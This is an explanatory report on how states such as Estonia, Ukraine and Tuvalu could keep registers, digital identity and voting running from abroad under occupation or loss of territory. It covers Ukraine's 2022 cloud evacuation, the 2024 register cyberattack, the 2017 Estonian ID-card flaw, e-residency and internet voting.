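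The auditors recommended setting a realistic, funded timetable or, failing that, choosing the most important systems to move first. They asked the ministry to reply by 22 September 2026, but no reply appears to be public. The printed text of Holm's speech, *Janar Holm* (2026), opens with the complaint that Estonia is good at writing plans but lacks the capacity to act on them.

### Estonia's plan to stay online

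Four days after Holm's speech, Cerulus and O'Regan described a new plan in Politico. They give its Estonian name as *hukukindlus*, the ability to withstand catastrophe, and compare it to Charles de Gaulle running Free France from London, but through the cloud. The plan applies if Estonia's data centres are destroyed or if foreign troops arrive and make it impossible to operate at home.

Tõnu Grünberg, the architect of Estonia's cloud backup plan, wants all critical public services to stay online in any circumstances, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Estonia builds cloud government backup in case of Russian invasion* (2026). Estonia is building applications for Azure, Amazon Web Services and its own state cloud, and setting up the system at its data embassy in Luxembourg and other secure sites in Europe. It will also host the state cloud elsewhere in Europe, according to Cole's *NATO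 state drawing up doomsday plan after sealing border with Russia* (2026).

Using several providers and countries should prevent one company's outage from stopping everything, provided that each service can run on more than one provider. An application built around Amazon's database tools may need months of work before it runs on Azure. Dividing the services among three clouds would make a complete shutdown less likely, but some services would still fail whenever any one cloud did. Sites in other countries also need their own legal protection, since the immunities in Luxembourg's treaty apply only there.

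Allan Allmere, who advises the justice and digital ministry on IT architecture, was more cautious than Grünberg. He said no country can foresee or remove every risk, and that in the worst case Estonia must at least keep a foundation for rebuilding its digital state. This could mean keeping stored copies and restoring many services slowly. Given the auditors' figures, Allmere's aim is much closer than Grünberg's to what Estonia could do in 2026.

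Parts of the plan date back to at least 2020, when e-Estonia described live databases in Luxembourg and additional locations as the next steps. *Estonia's Data Embassy Initiative* (Kolessova, 2023), a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, reports that the government announced in 2021 that it would open a second data embassy, but that two years later the one in Luxembourg was still the only one operating. The thesis also says that the Luxembourg site can run Estonian services in a crisis, but in 2026 it could do this for a few systems at most. Grünberg has since left the ministry, and in November he became chief executive of Levira, a technology infrastructure company, so others will have to carry out his plan.

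### Who may order the switch

If one server room catches fire, engineers can switch to another under standing instructions, without involving a minister. Moving the registers abroad during an occupation is a political decision, because it also removes power from officials at home. If the order takes effect at 17:00, a sale that a court official in Tartu approves at 17:05 does not count, even if she is honest and has not heard the news. The order must therefore specify which registers it covers and exactly when it takes effect, and it must come from someone whose authority the engineers and the host state accept.

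Deciding when to switch operations abroad would also be hard. Cole reports that in September 2026 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, set out a scenario in which Russia makes a limited incursion into Estonia to test NATO. The servers in Tallinn might then work normally while foreign troops held a border town. Switching too early could disrupt services for a million people and suggest that the government was about to flee. If the government waited until soldiers reached the data centre, the soldiers might already have changed the registers.

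One solution is to make the connection from Tallinn lapse unless an authorised person renews it, say, every twelve hours. The sites abroad would then stop accepting updates from a captured ministry even if nobody managed to send an order. But a damaged cable could have the same effect, and soldiers could force an official to renew the connection. An attacker could also forge an order to trigger the switch, disrupting the registers without having to break into them. Requiring two people in different places to confirm each order would make this harder.

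Neither the auditors' letter nor the press accounts of the plan name the person who would give the order. Estonia could settle this by law in peacetime, with a list of deputies in case the minister is killed or captured. The same law could make entries made abroad valid and let court officials work from another country. Without it, a bank might refuse to lend against a house if its registry entry was made in Luxembourg.

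Estonia's constitution provides for some of this. If another country attacks, the president can declare a state of war without waiting for parliament. If parliament cannot convene, the president can issue urgent decrees with the force of law, but the prime minister and the speaker of parliament must also sign them, so all three have to be free and able to communicate. The decrees cannot change the constitution, taxes or the state budget, so a government in exile might still need parliament to change its spending plans.

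An extraordinary session of parliament needs more than half of its 101 members. Parliament changed its rules during the pandemic to allow remote sittings, so 51 members could in principle meet by video from several countries. Someone would still have to verify their identities, which again depends on a working identity system. Members in occupied Estonia might be able to connect, but nobody could be sure that soldiers were not forcing them to vote a certain way.

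The constitution also extends parliament's term during a state of war. If the declaration of war was valid, this would weaken a rival faction's argument that the members' mandate had expired, but it might not prevent a split. Estonians in exile formed a government in Oslo in 1953, and the same year a rival group in Detmold, West Germany, backed a different acting head of state. Neither group had any registers to run, but if they had, an engineer would have had to decide whose orders to follow.

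## How Ukraine moved its registers out during an invasion

Estonia could plan its move abroad in peacetime, but Ukraine began copying its registers to foreign servers within days of the Russian invasion of 24 February 2022, while troops were advancing on Kyiv. The government stayed in the capital and kept control of most of the country, so Ukraine never tested how a government in exile would use the copies. It did learn how quickly a large state can move its data abroad and how much that data helps people during a war.

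### A law that kept data at home

Ukraine had a data residency law that required most government data and some private data to stay on servers inside the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud*. In December 2021, as Russian troops gathered near the border, the president signed a law on public registers that would also have banned the processing of Ukrainians' personal data abroad. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that parliament hoped to undo the ban with a bill on cloud services, but that the bill would take effect only six months after publication.

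Parliament passed the cloud bill a week before the invasion, and President Zelensky signed it in mid-March, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky signs law on cloud services*. By then the government needed a faster measure, so on 12 March the cabinet adopted Resolution 263, which let national and local authorities put their systems in clouds abroad. Three days later, parliament voted to allow backup copies of registers in Ukrainian embassies or foreign clouds until six months after the end of martial law. The copies could not go to occupied territory, Russia, or countries in a military or customs alliance with Russia, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*.

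The first storage devices had reached Ukraine about two weeks before the cabinet's resolution. Public accounts do not explain what officials copied in those two weeks, or on what legal authority. Waiting for full legal authority would have delayed copying during some of the most dangerous weeks for Kyiv.

### The list and the first devices

On the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell had lunch with the Ukrainian ambassador, Vadym Prystaiko, at the embassy in London. Maxwell ran government work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. They wrote out by hand a list of the data Ukraine most needed to save, including the population register, land and property records, tax payments, bank records, education registers and anti-corruption databases. Much of the list matches the ten databases Estonia had chosen to back up in Luxembourg.

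The lunch was on a Thursday, and Amazon says its devices arrived in Kraków, in southern Poland, that Saturday morning and reached their destinations in Ukraine by early Sunday. Three devices came from Dublin in the first days, according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief*. Each was a rugged, suitcase-sized case that could hold up to 80 terabytes of encrypted data. Ukrainian staff copied data onto the devices and sent them back to Amazon. Much of the data also left over secure network connections. Maxwell told the Los Angeles Times about tense waits at the baggage carousel for a "government in a box", but would not say where the devices went.

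### Why anyone carried data by hand

Amazon puts the total at over 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes. Network speeds count bits, and a byte is eight bits, so 10 petabytes is 8 × 10¹⁶ bits. A 1-gigabit line, a fast connection for an office building, carries 10⁹ bits a second:

8 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁹ = 8 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 926 days.

The same data fits into 125 loads of 80 terabytes. The line would take 7.4 days to carry one load, so a courier who takes a day to reach Poland with a full device is over seven times as fast. Filling the device over a 10-gigabit network inside the building would add about 18 hours.

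Ten such lines could have moved everything in 93 days if they had all kept working, but Ukraine could not count on that. In March 2022 a cyberattack cut the network of Ukrtelecom, the largest landline operator, to 13% of its capacity, according to DFRLab's *A Parallel Terrain*, a study of the war's effect on Ukrainian networks.

But the most important registers are much smaller than 10 petabytes. A register with a billion rows of one kilobyte each is one terabyte, which a 1-gigabit line can send in a little over two hours. Ukraine could probably have sent most of the registers on the embassy list over such a line. The devices were more useful for bulky material such as scanned documents, research data and whole banking systems.

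### How much moved

Most of the published figures come from Amazon. In late 2022 the Los Angeles Times reported that 27 ministries and 18 universities had taken part. Amazon's page, updated in April 2023, lists 42 government authorities, 24 universities and 100 government migrations (transfers of an organisation's data to Amazon's cloud). Amazon still gives the total amount of data as "over 10 petabytes" despite the extra participants, so that figure is best read as a rough minimum.

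The total also includes data from companies. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved 4 petabytes, which may be up to two-fifths of the total. The state has owned PrivatBank since 2016, though Amazon calls it a private bank. Amazon says the bank moved 270 applications from 3,500 servers in less than 45 days. A later AWS case study gives 500 applications and less than 43 days, perhaps because AWS counted applications differently.

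The bank moved quickly because it changed as little as possible. It first rented an environment that closely imitated its own and transferred its systems there largely unaltered. Fewer than ten of its IT staff knew how to build on AWS when the move began. The bank kept a full backup at its second data centre in Ukraine, which it did not finish moving until June 2023. The move to AWS was possible only because the authorities had suspended the rules that limited banks' use of public clouds.

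Ukraine also sent data to destinations other than Amazon. In June 2022, a deputy digital minister said that about 150 registers, or backup copies of them, had been moved abroad or were being considered for a move, according to GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country*. That number includes live systems, stored copies and plans, so it does not show how many services could have run from abroad.

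### What displaced people could do by phone

Diia, the Ukrainian state's app launched in 2020, holds digital identity documents and gives access to public services. It became more important when people fled without their papers. The OECD found that by the spring of 2022 the war had damaged or destroyed one in five of the offices where Ukrainians apply for documents. People also needed to prove their identity more often than before, and many mothers were leaving the country with children who had no passport.

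The Diia app let people show a digital passport or a simplified wartime identity document, register as displaced and apply for a monthly allowance. The state paid 2,000 hryvnias for an adult and 3,000 for a child or a disabled person into a bank account. Kuwait had announced its allowances to refugees by radio in 1990, whereas Ukraine took claims through an app and could check each one against its registers. This system depended on the registers, the app and the banks all working. Diia has since added an AI assistant that runs on Google's Gemini model.

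Other services came to depend less on location. From March 2022, company registrars could handle applications from anywhere in the country, and people could apply by email, according to CMS's *Ukraine further simplifies state registration procedures for legal entities during martial law*. Amazon says that moving education records to its cloud helped people prove their degrees to employers and let students in Poland and Moldova take their final exams.

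But the government deliberately closed the property and company registers when the invasion began, partly because owners might be forced to sell their homes at gunpoint. For almost eight weeks nobody could make an ordinary house sale, however safe the data was. GetMarket's *Ukraine has opened property and companies registers* (2022) dates the rules for reopening to 19 April, and even then only a limited number of notaries could register deals.

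### What the state could not do in occupied areas

A service hosted in Frankfurt is of little use to people whose town can't connect to it. In Mariupol, two engineers from the mobile operator Kyivstar kept the last working phone tower running by filling its generator with petrol by hand, until Russian troops disconnected it on 21 March 2022. In Kherson, Russian forces forced an internet company's staff at gunpoint to hand over control. According to DFRLab, Russia then routed traffic from occupied areas through its own networks, as it had done in Crimea after 2014, where its security service monitored what people sent.

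Residents who got around the blocks could still use some Ukrainian services, but Ukraine could not send them a police officer, a bailiff or a judge. Using the services was also risky, because soldiers who searched a resident's phone and found Diia would know that its owner still dealt with the Ukrainian state.

The registers also went out of date, which copying them could not prevent. Ukraine treats documents issued by the occupation authorities as invalid, except that papers showing a birth or death can serve as evidence. Parents of a baby born in occupied Donetsk generally need a Ukrainian court to confirm the birth before they can get a Ukrainian certificate. Many will not manage it, and their children will be missing from the population register.

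An intact land register could not stop other people from occupying absent owners' homes. The Los Angeles Times cites a June 2022 report that people in Mariupol whose homes had been destroyed were being moved into the homes of residents who had fled.

### What an occupier can use

Copying a register abroad leaves the original in place. An invader who captures a working copy can use it to look up which homes have absent owners, where former soldiers live and who receives a state salary, and to run his own administration.

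Afghanistan had this problem in August 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul and gained control of government databases. They also captured some of the handheld devices that American forces had used to scan fingerprints and irises. The payroll system for the Afghan army and police held about half a million records. These included details of recruits' relatives and the elders who had vouched for them, so one record could endanger a whole family. It is unclear how far the Taliban used the data to find people, but soldiers could not change their fingerprints as they could a leaked password.

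Staff can reduce the danger by wiping the servers before they leave. Some telecoms workers in occupied parts of Ukraine destroyed software to keep it from the Russians, according to a press report that DFRLab cites. Wiping is safe only if somebody has tested a copy elsewhere, and it cuts off local people who still need the service. Encrypting the disks and keeping the keys in another city is better, provided staff switch off the machines before a skilled captor can extract the keys from memory.

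A state has to weigh the risk that a register will be captured at home against the risk that it will be exposed abroad. The Odessa Journal reported that Ukraine's defence ministry decided to keep its register of conscripts inside the country, even though a change in the law let it put other systems in the clouds of NATO members. The ministry evidently worried more about who might read the register abroad than about its capture.

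### The attack of December 2024

On 19 December 2024, a cyberattack shut down registers run by Ukraine's justice ministry, which manages about 60 databases. Investigators suspected Russian military intelligence, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. For weeks people could not sell cars, file legal claims or register marriages digitally. Property sales and long leases required the real estate register, so most deals stopped, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine*.

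Officials promised to restore everything in about two weeks, but it took a month:

| Date | What reopened | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December | Three main notarial registers | 11 |
| 4 January | Registration of births, marriages and deaths | 16 |
| 10 January | Key services of the company register | 22 |
| 20 January | The remaining registers, including real estate | 32 |

The first three dates come from Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Ministry of Justice restores all key services of main state register* (2025) and the last from Baker McKenzie. Notaries did some work without the registers in the meantime. They then had five business days to add it to the registers, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack* (2024).

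The hackers claimed to have stolen and deleted more than a billion rows of data, including backup copies on servers in Poland, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian hackers launch large cyberattack on Ukraine's state registries* and Ukrainska Pravda. The justice minister, Olha Stefanishyna, said no data had been lost, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*.

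The restoration supports her on one point, since the ministry could not have reopened the property register if the hackers had destroyed every usable copy. But officials did not say which copy they used or what had happened to the one in Poland, and restoring the data does not rule out theft. If the ministry lost no entries, its recovery point was excellent. Its recovery time of up to 32 days was poor for a country whose government and staff were still in place.

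Storing a backup in Poland protects it from a missile aimed at Kyiv, but a hacker with an administrator's password may still be able to delete it. Distance does not help if the account that updates the backup can also delete it. In the Estonian Information System Authority's interview *Head of SSSCIP*, the head of Ukraine's cyber-defence agency advised Estonia to keep backups isolated from the systems in daily use.

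In April 2025, Ukraine's national cybersecurity centre reviewed the attack and decided that state bodies must keep backups inside Ukraine as well as abroad, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Cyberattack on the Ministry of Justice and «Ukrzaliznytsia», Ukraine's Digital Sovereignty* (2025). In early 2022, the government had been trying to get its copies out of the country.

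### Did the cloud save the state?

Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, said in November 2022 that Amazon's decision to help had "saved the Ukrainian government and economy". He was speaking at Amazon's conference in Las Vegas, where he signed an agreement for further support.

Microsoft reported in 2022 that an early Russian missile attack had targeted a government data centre. PrivatBank serves about 40% of the population, and its customers could still reach their money after the bank moved its systems out of its own buildings. A policy paper of June 2026, reported by dev.ua, credits foreign clouds with helping to keep registers, pensions and public services running in 2022 and 2023, although it also argues for more use of them.

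But the government survived mainly because Ukrainian soldiers kept the Russian army out of Kyiv. Ministers could meet, and officials could keep using many of their own offices and servers. If the capital had fallen, the copies would have mattered far more, and Ukraine would have faced all the problems of running them from exile. Staff, including the bank's engineers and the people who approved applications, also kept working under fire. The government also needed money to pay pensions. Allies provided more than $30 billion in budget support in 2022, about 400 times the $75 million that Amazon's effort cost, according to the Los Angeles Times.

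The state went eight weeks without its property register, one of its central functions, and did not collapse, which is evidence against Fedorov's stronger claim. The cloud probably helped the economy, through the banks, more than it helped the government survive. For the government, it was mainly insurance against a loss that could have happened at any time.

Russia's strikes on data centres in autumn 2026 show why it was worth moving the registers out. A drone attack on 23 September caused internet problems for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv (Antoniuk, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*, 2026). Over the next few days, Datagroup said that all its services kept running from backup sites after a strike damaged its data centre, but Cosmonova had to shut down a data centre and several television channels went off the air (Meduza,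 *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*, 2026). Russia's defence ministry said that the centres processed military intelligence, while Ukraine's foreign minister called them civilian infrastructure.

Some state services stopped too, including court services in Kyiv and passenger information boards in other regions. Deputy digital minister Vitalii Balashov explained in RBC-Ukraine's *Чи можливий "блекаут" звʼязку?* that a regional service may run on a server in Kyiv with no copy elsewhere. So more than four years after the evacuation, some public systems still depended on one building. A second site in western Ukraine might have kept many of them running just as well as one abroad would have.

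### What runs abroad in 2026, and who pays

The latest official count is from February 2025, when Fedorov said that more than 100 state registers and other systems had moved to the cloud (dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*). He did not separate live systems from backups, or foreign clouds from Ukrainian ones, so nobody outside the government can tell how many of these systems now run abroad.

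A resolution adopted that month lets data stay abroad after the war. It also sets a model contract and requirements for providers. The cabinet has extended the resolution's transitional period once, to 31 December 2026, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Cabinet of Ministers Extended Transitional Period for Public Procurement of Cloud Services*.

In November 2026 the digital ministry said it wants officials to decide system by system what goes to a cloud, and to spread systems among several Ukrainian and foreign providers, according to Bagnet's *Мінцифри презентує нову концепцію зберігання держданих із резервуванням у закордонних хмарах*. A copy would always have to stay in Ukraine, along with the main capacity and control of critical systems. The ministry has not published a technical standard for moving data between clouds, which it would need if a provider withdrew.

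Ukraine also wants a data embassy and is negotiating with Luxembourg and other countries, but has not chosen a host or decided whether to own the equipment. Balashov expects the site to have a status like an embassy's, though he accepts that Ukrainian law would not apply there (InternetUA's *Україна планує створити за кордоном дата-центр для державних даних* (2026)), a more careful description than Estonia's officials gave of their own site.

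Ukrainian cloud companies would prefer more of the work to stay in Ukraine. Three of them, De Novo, GigaCloud and Parkovy, formed an alliance in 2025 and warned that holding critical data abroad was a security risk, though they also have a commercial interest in keeping it in Ukraine. On 1 October 2026, Russian attacks damaged Parkovy's data centre in Kyiv so badly that the company said it could not reopen the site. The next day, Melnyk's *Які ризики має перенесення держсервісів за кордон через атаки РФ на дата-центри* (2026) quoted Tetiana Khabibrakhmanova, who heads a digital sovereignty alliance. She accepted that Ukraine needs a further backup abroad, but argued that the main systems should stay at protected sites in Ukraine.

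Amazon bore much of the early cost. A group of NATO countries now covers the cost for the security agencies, and almost all the money goes to Microsoft and AWS. The IT Ukraine Association's *Impressive dynamics review of the Ukrainian cloud services market in 2025* puts this spending at around 3 billion hryvnias, or roughly $70 million. No comparable figure is public for the civil registers, so it is unclear who would pay to keep the land register running abroad if a donor or a company withdrew support.

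## Identity, e-residency and voting for people outside the territory

Ukrainians who fled in 2022 could claim an allowance by phone because the state could check their identity. A government without territory would also need to check identity whenever a citizen abroad signed a contract, registered a birth or cast a vote. Estonians can already do most of these things online. Tuvalu has announced that it will offer this too, but it has no working digital identity system and does not give citizens abroad a vote.

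### From a key to a signature

A digital identity depends on two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. An Estonian identity card keeps its private keys in a chip, and the holder unlocks them with PINs. If the owner of a house signs a sale contract with her card, this is what happens:

1. When the state issues the card, the chip creates a pair of keys. The private key should never leave the chip, while anyone may see the public key.
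2. Officials confirm who the applicant is. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for keys, then issues a certificate, a small file that ties the public key to her name and is signed with the authority's own private key.
3. The owner enters her PIN. Her computer reduces the contract to a fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone alters a comma, and the chip uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature.
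4. The buyer's bank uses her public key to recover the fingerprint, then compares it with the fingerprint of the contract it received.
5. The bank asks the authority whether her certificate is still valid. If she had reported the card stolen, the authority would have revoked the certificate, and the bank would reject the signature.

RSA, a common way of making these keys, works with small numbers too. The primes 53 and 61 multiply to give 3,233. The public key is 3,233 together with 17, and the private key is 2,753. To sign the fingerprint 65, the chip raises 65 to the power 2,753, divides by 3,233 and keeps the remainder, 588. The bank raises 588 to the power 17, divides by 3,233 and gets 65 back as the remainder. Anyone who can split 3,233 into its two primes can work out the private key. The number on a real card has more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly split a number that long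 made from properly random primes.

### What a government in exile must control

To issue identities from abroad, a government needs its population register, officials who can check faces or fingerprints, and the private key that signs identity certificates. An occupier who captured that key could issue himself a valid identity in any citizen's name. The usual precaution is to keep a root key offline, in this case outside the country, and use it only to approve the issuing keys. The government could then revoke a captured issuing key and approve a new one. But revoking the key would also invalidate every genuine certificate signed with it, so the whole population would need new ones.

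The government also needs control of the service that confirms whether certificates are valid. Otherwise the occupier could revoke the exiled ministers' identities. Even with this control, the government would have to decide whether to suspend the certificates of people in occupied towns. Soldiers can force a woman to sign away her house with her own card, but suspending her certificate would cut off her access to government services.

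Private companies supply much of this system. Global Voices reported in 2017 that Trub and its successor Gemalto had made Estonia's cards since 2001, using technology from the chip maker Infineon. The Estonian company SK ID Solutions issued the certificates. A government in exile could print paper passports but would need a supplier for secure chips. Keeping the keys on phones would remove the need for cards, but the government would still depend on other companies.

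Other states also have to accept the exiled government's digital signatures. EU law gives a qualified digital signature the same legal force as a handwritten one if its supplier is on a member state's official list. If Estonia were occupied, the European Commission would need to accept Estonia's list from the exiled government and ignore any list issued by the occupiers in Tallinn.

### The card flaw of 2017

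In late August 2017, Czech researchers told Estonia that its ID cards had a serious flaw. Infineon's software chose primes with a recognisable pattern, which made the public keys much easier to factor. An attacker could work out someone's private key without the card or PIN, according to SC Magazine's *Estonia suspends national 760,000 ID cards found prone to encryption vulnerability*. The attacker could then log in or sign as that person.

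The researchers estimated that breaking one key of the length Estonia used would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing, so breaking 760,000 keys would have cost at least $15 billion. The flaw was therefore a bigger danger to a minister or a rich company director than to the whole population, though attacks tend to get cheaper. Estonia let people use the cards to vote online in October's local elections and suspended the certificates only in November.

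The flaw affected about 800,000 cards, held by more than half of the population, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), published by the state's Information System Authority (RIA). The suspension covered 760,000 of them. These still worked as ordinary identity documents, but holders could not use them to log in or sign until they renewed the certificates.

Engineers avoided replacing the cards because the chips could also make keys using elliptic curves, a method without the flaw. Holders downloaded new software, put the card in a reader and received new certificates and PINs. The bank SEB told customers in *Eight steps to renew ID-card certificates* (2017) to have pen and paper ready for the PINs and warned that the system might be overloaded. Holders could renew from home until 31 March 2018 or visit a police service office. Within a month, they had updated about 330,000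 cards, or 43% of those suspended. Some of the remaining holders may never have used their cards online.

Old contracts remained valid. A trusted time stamp on each signature could prove that the holder had signed before the flaw became known, according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* by Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company that worked on the repair. Without the time stamps, every contract signed with a vulnerable card might have been open to challenge.

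Remote renewal would suit a scattered people, since a citizen in Sydney could repair her card without visiting an embassy. But Estonia had its own engineers, a cooperative supplier, offices for people whose update failed, and other forms of identity. According to the bank LHV's *Important information for ID-card users*, customers with mobile-ID or Smart-ID, which both work on a phone, did not have to renew their cards immediately. A review quoted in Schneier's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (2017) recommended encouraging such alternatives and preparing to replace whole algorithms.

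Former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves said that Infineon found the flaw in February and that neither it nor Gemalto told Estonia, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*. If so, Estonia lost six months because it depended on its suppliers to report their own mistakes. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* has since advised governments to pool their influence when they buy such technology. A government in exile buying 10,000 cards would have almost no influence alone.

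### What e-residency gives a foreigner

Since late 2014, Estonia's e-residency scheme has also issued digital identities to foreigners who live elsewhere. An applicant pays a fee, passes a police background check and collects a card in person, often at an embassy. The holder can sign documents, log in to services that accept the Estonian card, and set up and run an Estonian company from anywhere, according to Baltic News' *E-residents have established over 30,000 companies in Estonia*.

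Estonia's e-residency does not give holders citizenship, a vote or the right to enter or live in the country. It also does not change where they pay personal tax. A designer in Lisbon who runs an Estonian company normally still owes Portuguese income tax, and Portugal may also tax the company if she manages it from there.

Estonia's e-residency scheme has more than 144,000 e-residents and 44,000 companies, according to its website, e-Residency. In 2025 it gained 13,828 e-residents, 20% more than in 2024, according to Fintech Baltic's *Estonia’s e-Residency generated EUR 125M in state revenue in 2025*. E-residents founded 5,556 companies that year. They start about one in five new Estonian companies.

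Estonia received €124.9 million from e-residents and their companies in 2025, 87% more than in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Estonia e-Residency generates €125M in 2025* (2026). Part of the increase came from an unusual number of companies paying dividends just before Estonia raised its income tax rate at the start of the year. As a result, the state collected about €29 million in January and February, according to The Baltic Times' *E-residents of Estonia contributed twice the expected revenue to the state*. Without those two months, revenue would still have been over 40% higher than in all of 2024.

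Estonian World's *Estonia’s e-residency posts record revenues* is more sceptical. It points out that much of the gain is concentrated and that the early hope was for 10 million e-residents. The scheme has reached 1.4% of that number. The revenue figure also includes tax from companies that some founders might have set up in Estonia anyway.

### Fraud and dirty money

The card proves who signed, but it does not show where the money came from. A criminal can apply under his real name, or pay someone with a clean record to apply and then secretly run the company himself. Police can check an Estonian's history far more easily than that of an applicant from a country that shares few records.

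Estonia's worst money-laundering scandal mostly predates e-residency. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion from customers outside the country passed through Danske Bank's Tallinn branch. Estonian banks then became much warier of foreign customers, and many e-residents struggled to open accounts. In 2020 Estonia also withdrew the licences of hundreds of cryptocurrency companies, many with little connection to the country. These cases show how easily a company can be registered in Estonia while its owners and customers are beyond the reach of Estonian police. They do not measure how much crime e-residency enables, because foreigners could own such companies without it.

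The state now wants to replace the plastic card and let people prove their identity remotely with biometrics. The change might bring in another €3 million to €9 million a year in tax. Critics quoted by Biometric Update warn of new identity risks. An impostor who fooled a remote face check would get a genuine certificate, and every later signature check would pass.

### Does e-residency show that a state can do without land?

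Siim Sikkut, the Estonian government's former chief information officer, compares Estonia with Tuvalu in e-Residency's *What makes a digital nation*. He says Estonia must be able to function digitally if "we didn’t have our country". E-residency shows that a state can identify people it rarely meets and earn money from them.

However, e-residents pay for access to a state that has territory. The designer in Lisbon wants an Estonian company because customers trust EU companies, a court can enforce her contracts and a bank or payment firm will give her an account. If Russia occupied Estonia, the exiled government might keep the company register open in Luxembourg, but her customers would ask which court could hear a dispute, and she could start a company in Portugal instead.

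Estonia's income from e-residency also depends on territory. Nearly 40% of the tax in the first half of 2025 came from labour taxes, probably including tax on the pay of staff who work in Estonia. The 2025 total was less than 1% of the state budget of about €18 billion. Tuvalu could copy the software, but it could not offer people a company registered in the EU. Its scheme would have to compete with offshore company registries, many of which attract people who want to hide money.

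### Voting from a laptop

In Estonia's local elections of October 2025, 270,818 of 594,117 voters (45.6%) voted online, according to the election website Valimised.ee (2025). In the 2023 parliamentary election, just over half of voters voted online.

To vote online, a citizen downloads the voting application, identifies herself with her card and chooses a candidate. The application encrypts her choice with the election's public key, and she signs the encrypted vote, like putting a ballot in a sealed envelope inside a signed one. Officials use the signature to check that she may vote and that only one of her votes is counted. They then remove the signatures, shuffle the encrypted votes and decrypt them with a private key, which several people must combine their parts of the key to use. If someone pressures her, she can vote again later, and a paper vote cancels the online one.

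For a short time after voting, she can also use a phone to check that the server received the right vote. Nearly 10% of online voters did this in the 2024 European election, according to RIA's *I-voting*. If malware changed ten votes and each affected voter independently had a 10% chance of checking, the chance that nobody noticed would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 100 changed votes, it would fall to about 0.003%.

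That calculation assumes that the malware changes the vote people check. In 2014 a team led by the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman rebuilt the system in a laboratory and showed that malware could record a voter's PIN, let her check her genuine vote, and cast a replacement the next time she inserted her card. The team advised Estonia to stop voting online. Election officials replied that such attacks were impractical in a real election, and Estonia has since added ways to prove that the count matches the stored votes. These additions help against tampering on the server but do much less against an infected laptop, so the critics' objection still has merit.

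RIA detected no attacks on election systems in 2024. *Local Elections in Estonia* (2025), a report by Council of Europe observers, called the 2025 vote well organised and transparent, including online. This is good evidence about procedure, but a 16-member delegation cannot inspect the computers of some 270,000 online voters. An ordinary fault at the start of the 2024 vote was more worrying for an exiled state. Some browsers flagged the voting application as malware until Google helped to fix the problem, and a government with no polling stations would have had no alternative to offer.

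The local elections also did not test voting by emigrants, because voters needed a registered address in the municipality, according to ERR News' *31.1 percent of ballots cast after 5 days of advance voting*. A constitutional amendment had also taken the local vote from residents with non-EU citizenship. The German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung reports that the electorate in Narva, a mainly Russian-speaking border city, fell from 42,743 to 27,240. Many of the people who lost the vote lived within walking distance of a polling station, while a citizen living in Canada could vote online in parliamentary elections.

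### Paper votes and distant parliaments

Pacific countries mostly use older methods for voters abroad. *The Absent Voters of the Pacific Islands* (Baker and Spinelli, 2025) compares 14 of them. Six allowed postal votes from abroad, and six, including Tuvalu, had no overseas voting. Nauru and Vanuatu let voters name somebody at home to vote on their behalf. This is cheap, but voters have to trust the person they name, and it would not work if nobody remained in the country.

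Vanuatu opened 22 polling stations abroad for its 2024 referendum, 13 of them in Australia. Voters at the overseas stations cast just over 5% of all votes. Polling stations protect secrecy better than voting at home, but they suit people who live close together. Postal voting reaches more places but takes longer. Waiting for postal votes delays results in the Marshall Islands, where about a third of voters live overseas. In Bougainville's 2019 referendum on leaving Papua New Guinea, officials sent out 435 postal ballots and got 313 back.

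Samoa's first attempt at online registration shows how one in-person step can undermine the process. By June 2025, Samoa had received 147 applications from citizens in 14 countries, but only ten applicants had completed their registration, probably because the required biometric scans were available only in Samoa. Citizens abroad would also have had to fly back to vote.

A dispersed people would probably do best with several voting methods. Internet voting could reach a nurse on a night shift in Perth, postal votes could serve as a fallback, and a few polling stations could open in cities where many citizens live. All of these methods need to share one electoral roll so that nobody votes twice.

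Once elected, members can meet by video. The Maldives' parliament met over Microsoft Teams in 2020, and Estonia allows remote sittings. Tuvalu would need to change its constitution first, because section 119, in Constitute Project's *Tuvalu 2023* (2023), requires parliament to meet "at such places in Tuvalu" as the head of state appoints. Because Tuvalu's sea boundaries are permanent, members could arguably meet on a ship above a submerged island, but that would be impractical as a regular arrangement.

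The quorum rule could cause worse trouble. Parliament normally needs just over half its members present, but if too few attend both the original sitting and the one after an adjournment, those present may proceed. With 16 members spread across three countries, a handful could validly pass a law while the rest disputed whether anyone had told them about the sitting.

### Who is Tuvaluan after two generations

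Under section 46, a child born abroad is a Tuvaluan citizen if either parent is, with no limit on generations. If 1,000 emigrants each have two children with a non-Tuvaluan partner, and those children do the same, there will be 2,000 children and 4,000 grandchildren, all citizens. If the emigrants and their children all marry other Tuvaluans, the same family size gives only 1,000 grandchildren. Citizenship by descent can therefore grow fastest among people with the weakest other ties to the islands.

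Tuvalu has allowed dual citizenship since 2009, so an emigrant can become Australian without giving up Tuvaluan citizenship. But section 97 of the constitution bars from parliament anyone who has acknowledged allegiance to another country by their own act, and new Australian citizens pledge loyalty to Australia. The emigrant therefore probably could not stand for election, but a daughter who was Australian from birth probably could, even if she had never been to Tuvalu.

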